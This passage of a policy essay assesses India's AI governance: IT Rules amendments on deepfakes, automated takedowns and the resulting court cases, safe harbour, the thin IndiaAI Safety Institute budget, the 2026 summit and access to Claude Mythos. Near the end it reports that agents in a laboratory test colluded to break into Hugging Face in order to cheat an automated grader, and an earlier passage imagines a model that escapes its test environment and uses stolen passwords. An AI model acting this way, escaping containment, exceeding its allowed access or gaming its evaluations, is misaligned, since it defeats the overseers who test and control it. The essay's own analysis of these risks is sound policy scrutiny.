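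In April, Amnesty International's *Submission on Draft Amendments* (2026) asked MeitY to withdraw the draft immediately. Amnesty argued that the definition was too vague to meet international standards on free expression, and that rules written for professional publishers were disproportionate for individuals. It also objected to emergency blocking without a hearing. That power isn't new, and according to IFF, it already covered social media posts through orders to the platforms. The draft would have added the committee and explicitly named users' posts. Because Vaishnaw heads both ministries, he would have been extending his own powers.

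MeitY does not appear to have adopted the March draft. While the consultation was still open, the ministry also proposed that labels on synthetic video stay clearly visible throughout. It had a sensible reason, since anyone can cut a label off the start of a clip. According to CADE's *Indian digital rights group criticises latest proposed changes to IT Rules*, IFF replied that platforms lose control of a video once users download and edit it, and that repeated changes during a consultation wear out the people trying to respond. More than 5,000 people had commented by the deadline.

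### Automated blocking, and the courts

The strongest evidence that the rules in force harm speech concerns a lesser-known part of the February amendment. Under Rule 4(4), large platforms previously had only to "endeavour" to use automated tools against certain content, including exact copies of posts they had already removed on official orders. The amendment made using these tools mandatory. Sinha (2026), in *India’s Opposition Party Takes Meta’s Automated Takedowns to Court*, reports that Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India under local law in the first half of 2026, up from 41,357 in the previous six months.

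Meta attributes the 130-fold increase to automated detection of "100% identical copies". One notice against a popular clip could therefore account for thousands of items, so officials didn't necessarily make 130 times as many demands. The total also doesn't show how many of the posts were lawful.

The individual cases are more troubling. Between late September and late November, Meta blocked birthday greetings, wedding invitations and tributes from the youth wing of the opposition Congress party. The wing's social media head petitioned the Delhi High Court on 25 November, saying the posts had only the name or photograph of Rahul Gandhi, the leader of the opposition, in common. Instagram also restricted the account of the cartoonist Satish Acharya. A system that matched only exact copies should not block a wedding invitation unless it reused a picture that Meta had earlier removed on official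 orders. Either a loose filter or a reused picture could explain the blocking without anyone at MeitY having targeted the opposition. But MeitY made the filtering compulsory, and Vaishnaw is accountable for that requirement even if Meta built the filter badly.

Vaishnaw is less responsible for the notices themselves, although MeitY's rules set the three-hour deadline for complying with them. Officials send many of the notices through Sahyog, an online portal that the Ministry of Home Affairs runs. According to government figures that Sinha cites, agencies sent platforms about 298,000 links between March and July 2026, and 82 per cent came from state authorities. Delhi's police sent notices in July over posts they considered "objectionable, abusive, and offensive". The Software Freedom Law Center, India (SFLC.in, 2026), a digital rights group, called those takedowns arbitrary and unconstitutional.

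Courts have ruled both for and against the government. In 2015 the Supreme Court upheld its main blocking power, Section 69A of the IT Act, partly because the section is confined to grounds such as national security and public order and requires written reasons and a chance to be heard. Critics say that notices under the IT Rules avoid those safeguards. The Karnataka High Court rejected that argument in September 2025, when it dismissed the social network X's challenge to Sahyog, a decision X appealed. A year earlier, in a case brought by the comedian Kunal Kamra, the Bombay High Court struck down a 2023 amendment that would have let a government unit mark posts about the central government as false. Platforms that kept those posts up would have risked losing safe harbour. The court found that the amendment, which MeitY made under Vaishnaw, went beyond what the Constitution and the IT Act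 allow.

In other 2021 decisions, the Bombay and Madras High Courts suspended parts of the oversight system for digital news until a full hearing. These interim orders were weaker than IFF suggested when it wrote that three High Courts had found the system "illegal".

No court has yet decided whether the February 2026 amendment is valid. The legal news site LiveLaw (2026), which had lost two Instagram reels about Supreme Court proceedings, has challenged automated blocking in the Delhi High Court. The court issued notice in that case on 19 November and adjourned the Congress case to 18 January. Kamra has a second case in Bombay, against Sahyog and the blocking rules. *Bombay High Court Gives Centre Till July 29 To Respond* (Benwal, 2026) reported that the government had still not replied by mid-July. Judges can also add to the pressure on platforms. In a public-interest case about deepfakes,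 the Gujarat High Court told X to join Sahyog, and X asked it in August to change the order, according to LiveLaw's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026).

### Removing safe harbour

In November 2026 officials went further and began to discuss withdrawing blanket safe harbour from social media platforms. Business Standard's *Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms* (2026) quotes an unnamed senior official as saying that a company whose algorithms rank, promote or suppress posts "is no longer just a pipeline". Services that only carry messages between users would keep their protection. The talks were preliminary, and Parliament would have to amend the IT Act to make the change. SFLC.in (2026) responded on 6 November with a statement that noted reports that the discussions also covered closer oversight of platforms.

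The official's argument has some force. Section 79 already protects only services that do not select who receives a message, and a recommendation algorithm comes close to doing so. Sahasrabuddhe (2026), in *Social media users also need a safe harbour*, likewise argues that lawmakers devised the immunity in the era of bulletin boards and should revisit it. But without safe harbour, a platform could be liable for the comedian's video from the moment it recommended it, before anyone had complained. The platform would then have a strong incentive to filter political satire in advance, without any police officer having to send a notice or give reasons.

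Officials also want to let deepfake victims ask platforms directly for removal, because most such requests now supposedly require a police complaint or a court order. MeitY's rules already give victims of intimate or impersonating deepfakes that right and require platforms to act within two hours, so the ministry could start by enforcing those rules if platforms are ignoring them.

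## Has the government neglected the risks of the most advanced AI models?

The deepfakes that worry Vaishnaw come from tools that almost anyone can already use. Other critics worry more about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at any given time, because these could do damage that older systems could not. A gang with no skilled hackers might use one to find flaws in software that dozens of Indian banks share, then attack all the banks in one night. Someone with little scientific training might use one to help make a biological or chemical weapon. A developer might leave a model working on a long task and discover days later that it had escaped its test environment and was using stolen passwords on other people's computers.

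These critics say the government neglected frontier risks. They make two checkable claims: that India did not require developers to test frontier models for dangerous abilities or to report incidents, and that it built little public capacity to evaluate the models itself.

The critics are nearly right about the legal duties. The Guidelines left testing and incident reporting voluntary. MeitY came closest to imposing a duty in March 2024 with its short-lived demand that companies seek permission, but it set no test. Its cybersecurity agency, the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), has since 2022 required companies to report cyber incidents within six hours, including attacks on AI systems. But that rule doesn't cover a developer that finds its own model giving useful advice about weapons, because no attack has occurred.

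### The IndiaAI Safety Institute

The government's response on capacity is the IndiaAI Safety Institute, but sources disagree about when it began. In December 2024 the government told Parliament, in an answer published by Rajya Sabha (2024), that it had held a consultation on the institute's framework, scope and operating model. Vaishnaw announced the institute the next month, according to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025). National Herald's *Is India ready for AI?*, written after the February 2026 summit, quotes a description of the Guidelines as "establishing new institutions", including the institute. In October 2026 a Hindustan Times opinion piece, *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), treated the institute as not yet set up.

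Much of this is a disagreement about what counts as an institute. Hindustan Times described such bodies as organisations that test AI models for risk and develop the science of measuring it. Vaishnaw announced a network in which the IndiaAI Mission, a programme inside MeitY, acts as the hub, and universities, companies and other research bodies take on projects as its spokes. A government magazine, New India Samachar (2026), still described it this way in March 2026.

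A network is cheap and uses experts where they already work. But a professor with a grant to build a deepfake detector has no reason to drop that project when a laboratory in California releases a new model, and someone has to examine the model within days for the result to be useful. IndiaAI's announcement does not give the number of staff or mention any power to demand access to a model. No statute provides that power, so a developer can refuse access.

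The safety budget is tiny. The government planned to spend 10,371.92 crore rupees on the IndiaAI Mission over five years (a crore is ten million). Of this, it allotted 20.46 crore to "Safe & Trusted AI", the part of the mission that contains the institute, according to the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026). That is 0.2 per cent of the total and a fifth of the allotment for overheads and contingencies. ThePrint's *India's AI Mission is flying blind without technocrats* converts the total to roughly $1.25 billion, which would put the safety share at about half a million dollars a year.

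The percentage is a little unfair, because most of the mission's money buys computing power, and safety research needs much less computing power. The absolute sum is harder to defend, and a shortage of funds does not seem to explain why it is so small. *India AI Mission* (2026), a budget note from the Takshashila Institution, a think tank in Bengaluru, shows that officials cut the mission's estimated spending for 2025–26 from 2,000 crore rupees to 800 crore.

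The mission has supported 13 safety projects. It chose eight in a first round, on themes such as bias, privacy, explainable AI, algorithm auditing and machine unlearning, according to a minister's answer published by Rajya Sabha (2025). Press Information Bureau (2025) reports that it picked the other five from more than 400 proposals. Three of those five detect deepfakes or forgeries, and a fourth measures gender bias in language models for agriculture.

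The fifth, called Anvil, comes closest to testing frontier models. The Tribune describes it as a penetration testing tool for large language models, meaning it attacks a model to find weaknesses. A bank could use such a tool to learn whether strangers can trick its chatbot into revealing account details, whereas a frontier test would measure whether the model could hack into the bank. Researchers might extend Anvil to test for such abilities, but none of the 13 projects has the dangerous abilities of frontier models as its stated subject.

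MeitY could have done more without waiting for Parliament. According to the Takshashila Institution, more than 85 per cent of the mission's computing subsidy has gone to developing Indian generative models. The ministry could have made safety tests a condition of that money. The tests would probably have found little danger, because Indian models are well behind the frontier, but they would have given testers some practice before a more dangerous model arrived.

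### The February 2026 summit

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026. Britain had started this series of summits at Bletchley Park in 2023 to discuss the gravest risks of advanced AI. A week before the Delhi summit, Transformer complained in *India's AI summit is trying to do too much* that safety, the sole focus of the first two summits, had become one of many topics spread over seven working groups.

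Abhishek Singh, who ran the IndiaAI Mission and helped organise the summit, told Transformer that the safety and security of frontier models "remain on the table". But he thought the conversation had moved on since Bletchley. He said officials still recognised the risks, but "over the last two years, the worst has not come true".

Singh said this, not Vaishnaw, but Singh's programme is part of Vaishnaw's ministry. The argument is weak because two years without a catastrophe are much weaker evidence about more powerful models than about the models of those years. The week before, Anthropic and OpenAI had both said that they were no longer able to exclude the possibility of serious danger from their newest systems.

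The summit's results mostly supported the critics. *India's AI Ecosystem* (Roy and Kushe, 2026) reports that more than 90 countries signed the summit's declaration and 13 companies joined a set of voluntary commitments. But IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* points out that the negotiators left frontier AI out of the declaration. The companies promised to share anonymised data on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages. At Seoul in 2024, companies had promised to define thresholds for intolerable risk and not to release a model if they could not keep its risks below them.

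This retreat began before India's summit, as France had already dropped the focus on safety at the Paris summit in 2025. Transformer expected Delhi to be a slight improvement on Paris. The Seoul promises had limited effect because several companies never published the safety plans they had pledged, so Delhi's milder text may have weakened safety efforts less than its wording suggests.

Two attendees who organised an informal meeting on AI safety that week reported that the programme had no formal safety track. They found panellists much franker about serious risks in private than on stage. They thought better of AI Safety Connect, a separate event nearby for about 250 people. Both were new to policy and saw only some of the several hundred sessions, so we can't judge the whole summit from their account.

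Ravindran, who chaired both the summit's working group on safe and trusted AI and the committee behind the Guidelines, gave a quite different account. His interview with the think tank Carnegie India, *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026), is the fullest defence of the summit. In it, he estimated that more than 60 per cent of the events dealt with "access, safety, cross-border collaboration, and related matters". That figure includes events on access to AI, which is a different subject from safety, so the share on safety in the critics' sense must have been smaller, and the share on frontier risk smaller still.

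His group did produce a plan for the Trusted AI Commons, a shared library of tests and good practice, and a guidance note on AI governance that 22 countries endorsed. The Commons had not yet received enough money to develop its own tools. Ravindran said that almost none of those countries would have supported a more prescriptive note.

### Whose risks come first?

Ravindran's better argument is about priorities. AI could improve basic health care, schooling and public services for hundreds of millions of people, and he thought it wrong to open that conversation with "a 0.0001 percent existential risk". His argument depends on that number, but he gave no basis for it. If the chance of disaster were one in a million, most governments would be right to put these improvements first. But the companies that build the models describe the danger as far more serious.

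Some specialists in frontier risk also doubt that a large summit is the right place to discuss it. Lucia Velasco of the Oxford Martin School told Transformer that it made no sense to discuss the latest model's rogue behaviour with every country. She and her co-authors had proposed a small group of leading AI countries and companies to address the safety of advanced systems, and a broader forum for public-interest uses. Only the United States and China can build frontier models, and most developing countries worry more about access to the technology.

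This is a good defence of the summit's agenda, but it doesn't excuse weak testing at home. India makes no large airliners either, but its regulator still decides whether Indian airlines may fly them. A country that depends on foreign models has, if anything, more reason to examine them itself, because it has no say in how their makers build them.

The government's critics don't agree among themselves either. IFF's complaints are about welfare, surveillance and caste. A debate about machines escaping human control can seem less urgent to a family that has lost its rice. The India Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and India's Industrial Strategy* calls for regulation of mass surveillance, propaganda and psychological harm. Ravindran thinks that emotional dependence on AI gets too little attention, and he named "existential risk" as one of the two most overused terms in the field.

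Safety specialists and rights groups need some of the same things, such as independent testers with legal access to AI systems and a duty to report failures. They are more likely to disagree about who should hold these powers. Safety specialists often want the work done close to the security services, because details of a dangerous ability can help an attacker. Rights groups have reason to distrust that arrangement, because India's central government can already exempt any state body from the data protection act on security grounds.

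### Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026, less than two months after the summit, the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model could find and exploit software flaws with little human help, and Anthropic thought it too dangerous for public release. Its Project Glasswing programme gave a dozen named partners and about 40 other organisations access to the model so they could repair their systems first. No Indian bank, government agency or technology company was among them, according to ThePrint's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026).

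Kazim Rizvi, who founded the policy think tank The Dialogue, told ThePrint that an attacker with one of the most advanced AI models would need only mediocre flaws spread across India's Aadhaar identity system and the financial systems connected to it, not one catastrophic flaw in Aadhaar. He wanted the government's new AI governance bodies, including the main one, which Vaishnaw chairs, to assess the danger formally.

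The government moved quickly on banking. On 23 April the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, met Vaishnaw, the heads of banks and central bank officials, and called the threat "unprecedented". They set up a panel led by the chairman of the State Bank of India to assess the danger and propose remedies. The Week's *From Nirmala Sitharaman to Ashwini Vaishnaw, why India is running scared* (2026) found no safeguard in place, other than the panel, if something went wrong. Three days after the meeting, CERT-In told organisations to assume that attackers could exploit a newly disclosed flaw within hours, and to install critical patches within a day.

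Getting access to the model took much longer. MeitY was already talking to Anthropic in April. Bloomberg Law's *Mythos Risk Prompts India to Test for Financial Software Flaws* (2026) reported that, according to unnamed officials in late May, Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services, two of India's largest technology companies, were testing their software for weaknesses that Mythos might exploit. Infosys wanted to patch Finacle, its widely used banking software. But on 3 July Krishnan, MeitY's secretary, was still negotiating with the United States for access to Glasswing. IANS's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026) reported him as saying that India had begun testing critical systems anyway and could do 60 to 70 per cent of the work with models it already had.

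CERT-In got access to Claude Mythos around the start of November, nearly seven months after the announcement. Ministry sources told the Press Trust of India that the agency would go slowly because "the cure should not be worse than the problem", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026). Caution is sensible with a tool that could expose weak points in the systems it examines.

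Vaishnaw can't be blamed entirely for the delay, since an American company and probably the American government decided who could use the model. But India still compares poorly with Britain, whose AI Security Institute published its own evaluation of Mythos on 13 April, six days after the announcement. Britain may have had access only because it is a close American ally, but it also had a team that could tell Anthropic something useful about its model, and India had no similar team.

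The Takshashila Institution's *Three Things India Should Do in the Age of Accelerated Vulnerability Discovery* argued that India should press for early access with a different bargaining chip, the more than 2,100 technology and business centres that foreign companies run in the country. Many of the centres belong to members of Glasswing, and the companies would suffer too if a cyberattack cut the power in Bengaluru. The brief also recommended that India write the exchange of information about AI's cyber abilities into its technology agreements with the United States, Britain, Australia and the European Union, and take a larger part in the bodies that set internet standards.

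Its other proposal was a small task force under the National Cyber Security Coordinator, which would track frontier models that could help attackers and would prepare plans for operators of critical infrastructure. The researchers wanted outside specialists on it because the government "currently lacks sufficient in-house frontier AI expertise". ThePrint made a similar complaint about the IndiaAI Mission, calling India an outlier among serious technology nations for not keeping technical judgement inside the institution. The task force would only make recommendations, which suits a government short of experts but would leave India without anyone who could give developers orders.

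### The September debate on AI agents

Over the summer, the argument widened from what people might do with frontier models to what the models might do by themselves. Ravindran and Joshi (2026), in *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, describe how AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a test at a leading laboratory. The test involved around 1,200 agents, which sent one another over 70,000 messages. Without being told to by any human, roughly 700 of them worked together to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts a large share of the world's open AI research. They were trying to find out how an automated grader worked so that they could cheat it more convincingly.

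Ravindran and Joshi concluded that India needs independent checks, rules on who may use the most powerful systems and mandatory reporting of incidents. They called India's guidelines "thoughtfully drawn up" but said the country still lacked experts whose daily job is to measure, monitor and inspect. Less than a year earlier, Ravindran had chaired the committee that preferred voluntary measures, so this is perhaps the most damaging assessment of the government's position. In October 2025, a month before the guidelines appeared, he had already co-written a discussion paper, *AI Incident Reporting Framework for India* (Raju and Ravindran, 2025).

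Three days after his September article, Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) presented both sides of the argument over binding rules. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, an AI testing specialist and chief technology officer of AiEnsured, wanted an independent regulator "with actual teeth" that could demand tests, investigate incidents, order fixes and delay a release. He would keep low-risk uses under voluntary standards. Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs TalentiFi-X, argued that India is "overwhelmingly a deployer of others' models", and that a blanket law would burden start-ups that only build on those models. He preferred binding rules for uses such as hiring, credit and public services, and voluntary rules for the models until an Indian laboratory trains at frontier scale or a system causes widespread harm in India.

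Mangalwedhe is right that Indian law has limited reach. A regulator in Delhi could not have stopped agents in a foreign laboratory from attacking Hugging Face, and it can't stop a criminal abroad from using a foreign model against an Indian bank. But it could delay a model's release in India and require companies operating there to report what goes wrong. His second trigger is also flawed, because the rules on models would arrive only after the disaster they are supposed to prevent. Both men agreed that India needs the ability to test AI systems independently, which it could build without settling the argument about a law.

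According to Business Standard's summary, the government held that India had no reason to slow down because its efforts centred on applications and on models suited to people's needs. This is an argument against a pause, but neither Padmanabhuni nor Mangalwedhe had called for one. In late October the telecom regulator went further than MeitY, with draft guidelines that would require operators to report serious AI incidents and set up safety committees. According to Free Press Journal, ministry sources welcomed this but were wary of doing the same across the economy, saying that "if MeitY gets tight, it affects everyone".

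From April to November, the government responded mainly to a cybersecurity threat and to India's lack of access to one model. The bank panel, the patching advice, the software tests and the talks with Washington were useful for that purpose, but India could not use them to find out whether a new model could help someone make a weapon, or whether an agent would stay within the environment its developer had put it in. The delayed consultation paper on an AI law could cover both questions. But when Vaishnaw announced the paper in October, Prokerala quoted him as saying that its most important subject was "safety related to AI use". A law on use might leave out the tests that a developer should run before anyone uses a model.
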